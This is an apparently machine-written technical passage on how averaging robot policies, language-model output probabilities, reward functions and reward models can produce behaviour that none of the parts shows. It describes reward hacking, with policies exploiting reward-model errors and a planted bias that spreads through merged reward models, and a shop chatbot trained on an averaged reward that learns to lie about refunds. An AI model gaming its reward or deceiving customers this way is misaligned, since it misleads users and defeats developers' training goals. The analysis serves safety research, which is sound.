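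The behavior of CVaR under lotteries also makes claims about CVaR harder to check. Suppose a developer forecasts a new policy's CVaR and an auditor wants to score the forecast against what later happens. Squared error works for forecasts of an average, because the true average has the lowest expected penalty. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves that no penalty works this way for forecasts of CVaR alone. If one did, a forecast of 1 would have the lowest expected penalty for both policy A and policy B. The expected penalty under a lottery is the average of the two, so 1 would also be the best forecast for the lottery, but the lottery's CVaR is 1.25.

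Gneiting's condition requires that if a risk measure assigns two distributions the same value, it also assigns that value to every lottery between them. For the class of risk measures that *Elicitability of Return Risk Measures* (2023) examines, the condition also implies that any lottery between two accepted distributions is accepted, and likewise for two rejected ones.

### When a coin toss beats both options

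A lottery can be worse than both of its ingredients under a CVaR cap, but better than both under other standards. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) studies when a random decision has less risk than every fixed one. This never happens if the decision maker knows the relevant probabilities and a lottery's risk is never below that of its least risky ingredient, as with CVaR. Randomizing can reduce risk if the probabilities are uncertain and the decision maker guards against the worst possibility.

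For example, suppose one of two corridors has a faulty door that injures someone on 2% of trips, and nobody knows which corridor it is. The building's owner requires a delivery robot's chance of causing an injury to be at most 1.5%, wherever the door is. Always using the same corridor fails, whether left or right, because the faulty door might be there. Choosing a corridor by tossing a fair coin passes, because the chance of an injury is then 1% wherever the door is. Here the acceptable set is convex, but the unacceptable set is not, because mixing two unacceptable policies gives an acceptable one.

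Fairness can produce the same pattern without any such uncertainty. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system has one treatment slot and two patients with equal need, and the hospital requires each patient to have at least a 40% chance of getting it. Always choosing the first patient fails this requirement, as does always choosing the second, but a fair coin toss meets it. The acceptable probabilities of choosing the first patient form a single range, from 40% to 60%, with unacceptable ones on both sides. The toss still gives the slot to only one of two patients with equal need, but it gives both a real chance.

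The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind in 1967 against John Harsanyi's theory of social welfare. Harsanyi had argued that if individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and society respects what everyone agrees on, then society should maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose the slot is worth 1 to whoever gets it and the weights are equal. Giving it to either patient yields a total of 1, and the toss yields an expected total of 1. By Harsanyi's sum, all three options are equally good, but Diamond thought the toss was strictly better.

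Diamond's view conflicts with the independence axiom, which ranks two lotteries that differ only on tails by their outcomes on tails. If A and B are equally good, a fair coin toss that gives B on heads and A on tails is exactly as good as one that gives B either way, which is the same as choosing B. So anyone who considers the two patients equally deserving and still strictly prefers the toss violates independence.

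Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society must be at least as rational as its members and so must obey the axiom too. Defenders of Diamond answer that social choices should follow social norms, including fair procedure, rather than a theory of individual choice. A planner could express this view by maximizing p(1 − p), the product of the two patients' chances, where p is the first patient's chance. The product is 0 for both fixed policies and ¼ for the fair toss. It is also quasi-concave, so the acceptable set is convex at every threshold.

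Another response still adds up individuals' values but changes how individuals value chances. If each patient values a 50% chance of the slot at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the toss has a total value of 1.2 and beats both fixed policies. Patients who value chances this way violate expected utility theory.

### Why not toss again?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a parent with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. The parent is indifferent about who gets the treat but strictly prefers to toss a coin. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that the parent prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. If the parent accepts this argument, the loser can repeat it after every toss, and nobody ever gets the treat.

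Critics of such preferences see this as an inconsistency that others could exploit. The parent's natural answer is that Benjamin has had his chance, and that this still matters after the coin has landed. Gul and Lantto (1990) report in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* that Machina replied that critics assume the decision maker must ignore past risks. That assumption is a version of independence applied over time, so it can't serve as a neutral argument against someone who rejects independence.

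Betweenness, the condition in Gul and Lantto's title, is weaker than independence. It requires a lottery between two options to rank no higher than the better option and no lower than the worse one. The parent violates the first requirement, and a CVaR cap violates the second. If betweenness holds and "acceptable" means at least as good as some reference option, then a lottery between two acceptable options is acceptable, and a lottery between two unacceptable options is unacceptable.

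Defenders of expected utility can account for the parent's preference by describing the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because the parent picked her" are then different outcomes. Suppose the first is worth 1 and the second 0.8, with the same values for Benjamin. The toss is then worth 1 and either direct choice is worth 0.8, so the parent prefers the toss without violating independence. This also explains why one toss is enough. Once Abigail has won fairly, giving her the treat is worth 1, and another toss can't improve on that.

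This method can excuse almost any preference. An owner who rejects the lottery between policies A and B could say that losing 1 after a toss is worse than losing 1 without a toss, and the axiom would no longer rule anything out. One answer is to allow a distinction only when there is a good reason to care about it. Benjamin's claim to a fair chance seems to be such a reason, and it is hard to find one for the owner. A technical problem remains because the standard theory requires a ranking of all lotteries over outcomes, including one in which "Abigail wins a fair toss" is certain, but a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair.

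Under the fuller description, any score for the scheduling system must account for how the system chose, for example through a record of the toss. The toss is then no longer an average of the two fixed policies, because it leads to outcomes that neither can produce. Under either description, the hospital can't conclude that the toss is unacceptable just because it rejected both fixed policies.

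## Averaging actions and output probabilities

Designers can average two policies' actions or action probabilities at every step, instead of choosing one policy by lottery. Either kind of averaging can produce behavior that neither policy shows on its own.

### Why squared error learns the mean

The cloned robot that drove into the pillar had learned the mean of its demonstrations. Squared error has this effect whatever the demonstrations look like. If the demonstrated actions in some situation have mean m and variance v, an output a has an average squared error of

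v + (a − m)²

Training can't change v, so the best output is m, even if no demonstrator chose it. An uneven split may not help. If 70% of demonstrators steer +1 and 30% steer −1, the mean is 0.4, and steering by that amount still hits the pillar.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robot arms, where quite different joint settings can put the hand in the same place. For example, an arm with two segments can often reach a cup with its elbow bent up or down. Averaging the two settings straightens the arm, so it reaches past the cup.

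One way around this is to have the network score actions instead of outputting one. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, trained a network to score any pair of observation and action, and the robot then searched for the action with the best score. Two good actions can both score well while the action halfway between them scores badly. They compared this method with squared error on a real robot arm, with 60 trials per method for each task:

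| Task | Average success, scored actions | Average success, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red and then a green block into assigned slots | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| Push both blocks into either slot, in either order | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of tolerance | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Sort blue blocks from yellow ones | 48.3% | 19.6% |

Averaging between alternatives probably doesn't explain most of the gap. If it did, the gap should be widest on the task that allows either order, but it is narrower there than on the fixed-order task. This comparison is imperfect because the either-order task had 410 demonstrations and the fixed-order task had 95. The widest gap is on the insertion task, where the robot must change its behavior abruptly. Florence and colleagues argue that ordinary networks blur such changes.

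In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a network starts from random numbers and refines them in repeated steps into a short sequence of actions, an approach that has since become common. Across 15 tasks, the method improved on earlier ones by an average of 46.9%. When a real robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, the method succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% and 0% for the best versions of two older methods. In a simulated version, where the robot could go around the block on either side, it used both sides about equally often and kept to one side within each run.

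### How random noise avoids the mean

Many current robot models generate actions with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. These include π0 and π0.5, two widely used models, according to *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026). Flow matching also trains with squared error, yet it doesn't learn the mean. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) explain in *MARS Policy* that it still averages, but with the random starting point as an extra input to the network.

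In the pillar example, half the demonstrations are at −1 and half at +1. During training, the network receives a blend of a demonstrated action and random noise and learns, in effect, to predict the action. Suppose the blend has the value 0.5 and the noise follows a standard bell curve. If the blend is 10% action and 90% noise, it contains little information about the action, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.06, close to the mean. If the blend is half action, the best prediction is 0.76, and at 80% action it is above 0.99. When the trained system generates an action, it starts from noise and moves through these stages in order, so a small random lean to one side grows until the action is close to −1 or +1.

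Generative policies, which turn noise into actions, can still fail when there are acceptable routes on both sides of an obstacle. A smooth network that sends some noise to the left route and some to the right must send the noise in between somewhere, and that may be into the obstacle. Datres and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation tasks. On two tasks with 16 routes each, generative policies covered nearly all the routes, but only 37% to 52% of their runs succeeded.

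Jia and colleagues add noise mainly where demonstrations branch. Elsewhere, their system starts from the robot's recent actions. On four real tasks, they report a 16.67% improvement in average success over flow matching and 83.2% less delay in computing actions.

### How often demonstrations really branch

Generative policies became popular partly because they can represent several ways of doing a task, but this may not be why they succeed. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow matching with squared-error training on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow matching was clearly better only on a few that needed high precision.

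Pan and colleagues also had a flow-matching policy sample 64 actions at each decision and execute their mean. Success fell from 97% to 95% in simulated block pushing, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% in hanging up a tool. The mean should have failed badly if the samples had been split between left and right. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) report in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* that averaging also made little difference in larger pretrained robot models.

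This is likely because the demonstrations in these benchmarks rarely show more than one way to act in the same situation. Datres and colleagues estimated that demonstrations in five popular simulation benchmarks contain 1.0 to 1.2 distinct ways of acting per situation. Pan and colleagues suggest that a robot's observations have so many dimensions that the same observation rarely appears with two conflicting actions. A network can then learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one.

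Zhou and colleagues offer another explanation for the weakness of squared error: a minority of examples with large errors dominate training. They replaced squared error with a loss that gives such examples less influence. On a set of humanoid tasks, their policy succeeded in 50% of trials, against 42% for flow matching and 36% for squared error. But the policy still outputs a single action, and they recommend it for tasks where demonstrations rarely branch.

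When demonstrations do branch, averaging them can fail completely. Policies trained with squared error had no successes on any of Datres and colleagues' four simulated navigation tasks. They also had none on a real surgical robot, whose demonstrators had grasped tissue in one of two ways. One generative policy learned only one of those ways and still succeeded in 85% of trials. A robot needs to choose one acceptable behavior, not reproduce them all. High scores on the usual benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that averaging is safe when demonstrations branch, and developers would have to test those cases separately.

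### Two averages of probabilities

Language models produce probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. No token is halfway between "left" and "right", but we can average the probabilities in at least two ways.

The arithmetic average of policies A and B gives each response r the probability ½A(r) + ½B(r). For whole responses, this is the same as a fair lottery between the policies. The geometric average multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

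G(r) = √(A(r) × B(r)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the square roots over all responses. With unequal weights, the formula uses A(r) to the power 1 − t and B(r) to the power t. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasps' nest. The chatbot can suggest calling an exterminator (x), using a commercial spray (y), or pouring gasoline on the nest and lighting it (z). The developer allows at most a 10% chance of z.

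| Response | Policy A | Policy B | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (exterminator) | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.4505 | 0.189 |
| y (spray) | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.4505 | 0.189 |
| z (gasoline) | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.623 |

Both policies pass, and so does the arithmetic average, at 9.9%. The geometric average recommends gasoline 62% of the time.

This happens because geometric averaging favors responses that neither policy makes very unlikely. Policy A gives x a probability of 0.900, but B gives it only 0.001, and the square root of their product is 0.03. The same is true of y, with the policies reversed. Both policies give z 0.099, so its value stays at 0.099. The three values add up to 0.159, so rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by about 6.3. Even with weights of 90% for A and 10% for B, z has a probability of about 18%, nearly twice what either policy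 gives it.

The same mechanism can also suppress a bad response. Suppose A gives z a probability of 30% and x 70%, while B gives z 0.01% and x 99.99%. A exceeds the 10% limit, and so does the arithmetic average, at about 15%, but the geometric average gives z only 0.65%. If B gave z a probability of exactly zero, the geometric average would too, regardless of the probability A gave it. Geometric averaging therefore works well when at least one policy nearly rules out each bad response, and badly when the policies allow the same bad response and disagree about everything else.

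Z measures how much the policies overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no response in common, in which case the geometric average doesn't exist. Z also limits how likely a bad response can become. The square root of the product of two probabilities is never more than their ordinary average. So if each policy has at most a probability c of giving a bad response, the square roots for all the bad responses add up to at most c, and dividing by Z gives a probability of at most c/Z. With c = 10% and Z = 0.159, the bound is 63%, and the example nearly reaches it.

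For long answers, this bound is usually too weak to help. If two models have an overlap of 0.99 at every token, their overlap over a 500-token answer is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. The bound then gives a guarantee only if c is below about 0.7%.

### Mixing token by token

The arithmetic average is safe for whole answers because every answer comes from one policy. Averaging at every token can be dangerous because it can switch between policies partway through an answer, as the robot did when it tossed a fresh coin at every step.

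Suppose a patient may take at most four tablets a day. Model A always answers "one tablet, four times a day", and model B always answers "four tablets, once a day". If a coin toss picks one model for the whole answer, the answer is always safe. If the system instead averages the models' probabilities at every token, the first number is equally likely to be "one" or "four". Suppose each model then predicts its usual ending, whatever the first number was. A quarter of the answers will be "four tablets, four times a day", a total of sixteen tablets, which neither model ever recommends on its own.

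A real language model's output depends on the earlier text, so model A might well continue "four tablets" with "once a day". But model A never produces that opening by itself, so tests of its own answers don't cover this case.

The system can avoid this by updating the weights as it writes. After each token, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the token, then rescales the weights. In the example, once the first number is "one", B's weight drops to zero and A finishes the sentence. This gives exactly the same probabilities as choosing one model at the start.

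Chi and colleagues note a similar problem in robots. If a policy samples each action independently, successive actions can come from different valid paths, so the robot jitters between them. Their system instead samples a sequence of actions and carries out part of it before planning again. Carrying out eight steps at a time worked best on most tasks, because the robot reacted too slowly with longer sequences.

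### Combining models during generation

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses geometric averaging to predict the result of reinforcement learning without running it. The method starts with several models trained from one original model, each on a different reward. For a new reward, it scores a small set of sample answers and uses regression to choose a weight for each model. It then combines the models' probabilities at every token. The formula for combining them comes from a result about averaged rewards, which the next section explains.

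In one test on math problems, researchers combined a model trained for correct answers with one trained for a target length, then compared the combination with models trained on both goals. The combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the jointly trained models in accuracy and within 15 tokens in average length. The better single model differed from them by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. The method also worked fairly well with learned reward models, including one pair that scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

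These are good results for average behavior, but we can't learn much from them about a limit on rare harmful answers. Hamidieh and colleagues say they have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures that the sample answers miss. They also point out that taking the geometric average at each token does not generally give the geometric average over whole answers, which would require summing over every possible answer.

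This difference can determine whether a mixture stays within the limit. Suppose each chatbot asks where the wasps' nest is half of the time and otherwise gives advice with the probabilities in the table. Each then recommends gasoline 4.95% of the time. The geometric average over whole answers recommends it 8.5% of the time, which is within the limit, but the token-by-token version recommends it 31% of the time, which is not. Averaging over whole answers makes advice less likely overall, because the models disagree about which advice to give but agree on how often to ask the question. The token-by-token version chooses between asking and advising before it reaches the tokens on which the models disagree, so it still gives advice half of the time.

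*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) avoids this problem by combining scores for whole answers. One model writes several candidates, every model or reward function in the pool scores each one, and the system picks a candidate at random, with better-scoring ones more likely. The result is always a text that one model wrote. But geometric averaging can still favor a shared fault. If policy A writes the candidates and each policy has a weight of 1/2, the chance of gasoline is 9.9% with one candidate and approaches 62% as the number of candidates grows.

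Wang and colleagues' weights don't have to add up to 1 and can be negative. Their method starts with a weight of 1 for every member of the pool, which in the wasp example would give gasoline a probability of 84%. It then adjusts the weights using a small set of questions with known answers. They report that the method made the system more robust to faulty reward models on visual questions and math problems while preserving performance.

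They also calculated the effect of shared errors in a simplified setting with yes-or-no questions. Suppose each of ten models is right 84% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best combination is right 99.9% of the time. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the best combination is right 91% of the time, and adding more such models cannot raise this above about 92%. Developers who want to combine models for safety should therefore check both how often each model is wrong and whether the models make the same mistakes.

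## Averaging reward functions

Developers can average two reward functions and train a single policy on the result, instead of combining two trained policies. A policy that is best under both rewards is also best under their average. But if the two rewards have different best policies, a third policy may be best under the average, and it can be unacceptable even if the other two are acceptable.

### When both rewards favor the same policy

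Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and looks for reward functions under which it is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected score. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all such reward functions. They form a convex cone, a set that contains the sum of any two members and every nonnegative multiple of each member. A weighted average is a sum of such multiples, so the set also contains every weighted average of its members, which makes it convex.

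To prove this, write r · d for the expected score, under reward r, of a policy with visit counts d. Let d* be the visit counts of the policy we started with. If that policy is optimal under r₁ and r₂, then for every possible d,

r₁ · d* ≥ r₁ · d and r₂ · d* ≥ r₂ · d

Multiplying these inequalities by any nonnegative numbers a and b, then adding them, gives

(ar₁ + br₂) · d* ≥ (ar₁ + br₂) · d

The policy is therefore also optimal under ar₁ + br₂. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves the same result for continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles.

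Optimality guarantees little about a policy's behavior when many policies tie. If the reward is always zero, for example, every policy is optimal, and training could produce any of them. Averaging two rewards doesn't make this problem worse if some policy is optimal under both. That policy scores the maximum under each reward, so any policy that matches its average must also score the maximum under each. The optimal policies under the average are therefore exactly those that are optimal under both rewards. So if all the optimal policies under one of the rewards are acceptable, all the optimal policies under the average are too.

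### When they favor different policies

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot to refund a broken kettle a few days after the return period ended. The chatbot can grant the refund, refuse and explain the rule, or falsely say the refund is on its way. The shop accepts either honest reply but not the lie.

The developer's two rewards are the customer's rating at the end of the chat and the share of the price that the shop keeps. Most customers believe the lie and give the chat a fairly good rating. Later, 40% of customers complain and get a refund, so the shop keeps 60% of the price on average.

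| Reply | Rating | Savings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lie | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on ratings alone favors the refund, and training on savings alone favors the refusal. Training on the average of the two rewards favors the lie, because neither reward depends on whether the reply is true. The lie scores highest whenever savings get between 40% and 60% of the weight. A developer who tested only weights of 30% and 70% would see refunds and refusals, and might assume that the weights in between were fine too.

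*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a reward as a direction in the space of visit counts. The possible visit counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and an optimal policy's visit counts lie as far as possible in the reward's direction. The rewards that make a given corner optimal form a cone, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes as the corner's normal cone. The rewards that lead to an honest reply form two cones, one for the refund and one for the refusal, and the cone for the lie is between them.

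The same arithmetic can also turn two bad rewards into a good one. Suppose the middle option is an honest offer to repair the kettle, also scoring 0.6 on both measures, and the shop wants neither to refund everyone nor to refuse everyone. Each reward alone leads to an unacceptable policy, but the average leads to the repair offer. Developers hope for this result when they combine rewards for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness.

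### A compromise that no weights select

Now suppose the repair is slow and costs the shop 60% of the price, so it scores only 0.4 on each measure. It is still Pareto-optimal among the three honest options (refund, refusal and repair), meaning no other option does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The refund saves the shop less money, and the refusal gets lower ratings.

No choice of weights gives this repair the highest score. It scores 0.4 whatever the weights are, while the refund's score equals the weight on ratings and the refusal's equals the weight on savings. These two weights add up to 1, so either the refund or the refusal always scores at least 0.5. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (2020) describes this as a well-known limit of linear weighting, which can't find solutions that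 lie inside the convex hull of the others.

The developer could instead score each reply by the lower of its two rewards. The repair would then get 0.4 and the other replies 0. But standard reinforcement learning methods assume that scores add up from one step to the next, and the paper notes that scores of this kind don't. This makes longer tasks harder, though it doesn't matter for a single reply.

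### The case for weighted sums

If the shop can use lotteries, the repair is no longer Pareto-optimal. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a refund and a refusal gives an expected score of 0.5 on both measures, which is higher than the repair's score on each.

*A fungibility theorem*, a post by the LessWrong user Nisan, turns this into a general argument for weighted sums, using a theorem that Nisan credits to Stuart Armstrong. If the options include every lottery between policies, then every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the expected scores, with no negative weights.

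To see why, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores. A lottery between two policies lies on the line segment between their points, so the achievable points form a convex set. The points that would beat a Pareto-optimal policy on every measure also form a convex set, and none of them is achievable. A flat boundary through the policy's own point therefore separates the two sets, and its slope gives the weights. All achievable points lie on one side of the boundary, so none has a higher weighted sum than the policy. No weight can be negative, because some of the points that beat the policy would then fall on the same side as the achievable points. *Proof of fungibility theorem* gives the full proof for any finite list of measures.

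*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the corresponding result for reinforcement learning when policies can randomize. Without randomization, the choice of policy class matters more. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers separately, for each class of policies, whether weighting can find every Pareto-optimal policy in the class.

This is a good argument against avoiding weighted sums on principle. If a designer's alternative method gives a Pareto-optimal policy, some set of weights supports the same choice. Otherwise, the designer could improve one expected score without reducing any other.

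However, several policies may maximize the same weighted sum. With equal weights, granting every refund, refusing every refund, and tossing a coin between the two all maximize it. A developer who wants the coin toss can't reliably get it by choosing weights, and would have to add a requirement such as a minimum expected score on each measure.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem applies only to the measures on the list. The chatbot's lie is Pareto-optimal for ratings and savings, and it has the highest average when the two are weighted equally. A reward for honesty with a high enough weight would fix this, but the developer would have to think to include it.

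The argument also assumes that a lottery is worth exactly the weighted average of its possible outcomes, which Diamond denied in the case of the two patients. Commenters on Nisan's post also raised fairness. The shop might prefer to repair everyone's kettle, even at 0.4 on each measure, because a coin toss would treat customers with the same complaint differently. Nisan replied that the theorem assumes a source of chance that the measures do not include. This assumption makes the theorem consistent, but it also means the theorem does not apply to anyone who cares how the decision was made.

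Another commenter imagined someone who needs both food and water and can have 1,000 units of either one or 100 units of each. The number of days this person survives is roughly the smaller of the two amounts. Tossing a coin between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 of water gives an expected 500 of each, which is more than the balanced option's 100 of each. But the person dies after about a day with either outcome of the coin toss, and survives about 100 days with the balanced option. Measuring days of survival instead of food and water fixes the problem. In AI training, rewarding two qualities separately is risky when the value of one depends on how much there is of the other. For example, an answer that is very clear but completely wrong isn't half as good as one that is both clear and correct.

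Wei Dai and other commenters also objected that the weights depend on the available options. Suppose the shop wants to maximize the lower of its two expected scores. If the repair scores 0.6 on both measures, the shop chooses it over the refund and the refusal, and the repair also has the highest average under equal weights. Now add a voucher that scores 0.2 for ratings and 1.1 for savings, because it brings in new sales. The shop still prefers the repair, but under equal weights the voucher has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.6. Giving savings a weight between 40% and 44% would still select the repair, but the shop has to know which option it wants before it can find that range.

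Nisan's answer is to choose one policy in advance for all the situations that may arise, taking account of how likely each is. The theorem then applies to the whole policy, and one set of weights is enough. This seems right for someone who has a settled view of the probabilities and can commit to the policy, but developers often don't know what options a system will find after they release it.

People may also disagree about the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that the usual theorem about weighted sums of utilities fails when a system serves people with different beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben share a delivery robot on Saturday. Ana is 90% sure it will rain, and Ben is 90% sure it will be dry. If Ana gets the robot when it rains and Ben gets it when it's dry, each expects a 90% chance of having it. A sum of their utilities with fixed weights gives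 no reason to allocate the robot by weather. The sum would favor this arrangement only if its weights favored Ana when it rains and Ben when it doesn't.

Even well-chosen weights are useful only if training finds the best policy for them. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce process models, which describe how an organization does its work. When correct syntax received 60% of the reward weight, one model's syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward function. The paper attributes this to unstable training that left the model producing a narrow range of mostly invalid outputs. Another model responded partly as intended, so the same weights can have different effects on different models.

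### Training with a penalty for drift

Developers of language models usually combine the reward with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π, it is the average of ln(π(y)/ref(y)) over the responses y that π produces, where ref(y) is the reference model's probability of y. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

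average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference

where a larger β means a stronger penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. For a reward r, define the policy

πᵣ(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra turns the training objective into

β ln Z − β × KL divergence of π from πᵣ

Training can't change the first term, and the second is highest when π equals πᵣ. So πᵣ is the best policy.

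Now take two policies trained on r₁ and r₂ with the same reference model and the same β. Their geometric average is proportional to

√(ref × e^(r₁/β) × ref × e^(r₂/β)) = ref × e^((r₁ + r₂)/2β)

This is the best policy for the average reward. Averaging rewards before training is therefore equivalent to taking the geometric average of the trained policies, and Hamidieh and colleagues' method relies on this equivalence. Averaging rewards also has the same dangers, because any two policies that give every response some probability are the best policies for some pair of rewards. This includes the two chatbots whose geometric average recommended gasoline 62% of the time.

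A strong penalty limits the damage. Suppose the shop's reference model grants 49.5% of refunds, refuses 49.5%, and lies in the remaining 1% of cases. With exact training, the share of lies is as follows:

| Penalty β | Ratings or savings alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.0007% | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | Practically 0% | 60% |

Training on either reward alone almost eliminates the lie, so tests of the two separate models would not reveal the risk of averaging the rewards. Under the average reward, the lie scores 0.1 higher than the honest replies, which multiplies the reference model's odds of lying by e^(0.1/β). This factor is less than 3 when β is 0.1, but about 148 when β is 0.02.

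As with the wasp-nest chatbots, all this holds for whole responses but not for averages taken at every token. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) analyzes a way to correct the difference. The system writes several answers token by token and records how closely the models' predictions agreed. It then goes through the answers in order, always switching to one with more agreement than the current one and sometimes to one with less. In a small example, token-by-token averaging gives one opening a probability of 5/8 when it should be 1/2, and one round of correction reduces this to 17/32. However, the number of answers the method needs can grow exponentially with their length.

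Real training isn't exact either, so combining separately trained models can give different results from retraining one on the weighted reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combining the models at every token. The combined models generally balanced summary quality and faithfulness better than the retrained ones, but balanced harmlessness and humor worse.

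### Averaging several estimates of one reward

Ratings and savings are different goals, but developers also average several reward models that are all trained to predict the same human judgments. Training a policy against just one of these models tends to exploit the model's mistakes, so the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality of the policy's outputs falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

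If each reward model is within ε of the true reward for every response, their average is too, because its error is the average of their errors. The set of reward models with this accuracy is therefore convex. The response that the averaged model scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best response, because the model's score for each is off by at most ε.

It is hard for a reward model to be accurate for *every* response. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained groups of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Within each group, the models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models pretrained with different seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring response tends to select responses that the model has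 scored incorrectly.

In one test, averaging five reward models improved the choice of summaries. A single model or an average was used to choose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with the original system's output. Summaries chosen by single models won 85.3% of the time. Those chosen by averages of five models won 87.3% of the time when the models shared the same pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately.

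Some kinds of reward hacking persisted despite averaging. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, and shorter and less specific when the reward was for factual accuracy. Averaging didn't prevent this because all five models overrated the same features. Taking the lowest of the five scores would not solve the problem either, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it generally worked worse than the other methods they tried.

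Shared mistakes limit these averages, as they limited Wang and colleagues' combined models. If the models' individual errors are independent and typically about 1 point, averaging 25 models reduces them to about 0.2 points, but averaging any number of models does not reduce a half-point error that they all share.

The kettle example works the same way if we treat its scores as errors. Suppose one reward model overrates flattery by 1 point, another overrates jargon by 1 point, and both overrate lists by 0.6. Their average overrates flattery and jargon by 0.5 each and lists by 0.6. If the answers are otherwise equally good, training on the average would lead to lists, even though training on either model alone would not.

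### Merged reward models and shared bias

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. The result is one model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Human labels are noisy, and each training run memorizes somewhat different mislabeled examples. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the weights preserves what the runs have in common and weakens what each one memorized. In their summarization tests, a policy trained with the merged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Further training eventually made the policy worse, though merging more models delayed this.

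In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) studied policies trained on the average score of n reward models. Assuming independently drawn models and exact training with a KL penalty, they proved that as n grows, the trained policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the models' expected score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That second policy is the best possible for the penalty if the models are right on average, but if they share a bias, it is the best for the biased reward instead. The researchers also found that the harm from errors in the reward grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

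In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM against a bias that all the reward models would share. They first trained a language model so that, for prompts containing "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs favored the word itself. When two answers had similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

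Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. The share also reached 100% with WARM. With two other methods for making reward models more robust, it peaked at 59% and 67%, but the answers improved less. Policies trained with these methods beat the original model in 64% and 70% of comparisons, while the WARM policy won more than 90%.

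WARM could hardly have prevented this, because all of its reward models learned the same link between quality and the word "AI" from the same preference data, so averaging preserved it. Hahm and colleagues created this link deliberately and say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training. But when they chose the best of several answers, they found similar growth in more harmful biases, such as sexism and the promotion of particular brands.

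Correcting the reward models' bias is not enough either. Hahm and colleagues also used four independent reward models that preferred answers *without* "AI" when the content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers still increased the share that mentioned "AI", because the answers that mentioned it were better. That share stopped growing only when they trained a model whose answers with and without "AI" were about equally good.

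## Combining the judgments and preferences of several people

When developers pool many people's judgments to train a reward model, the pooled view can contradict itself or favor an option that everyone rejects, even if each person's views are consistent and reasonable.

### Three judges and a contract

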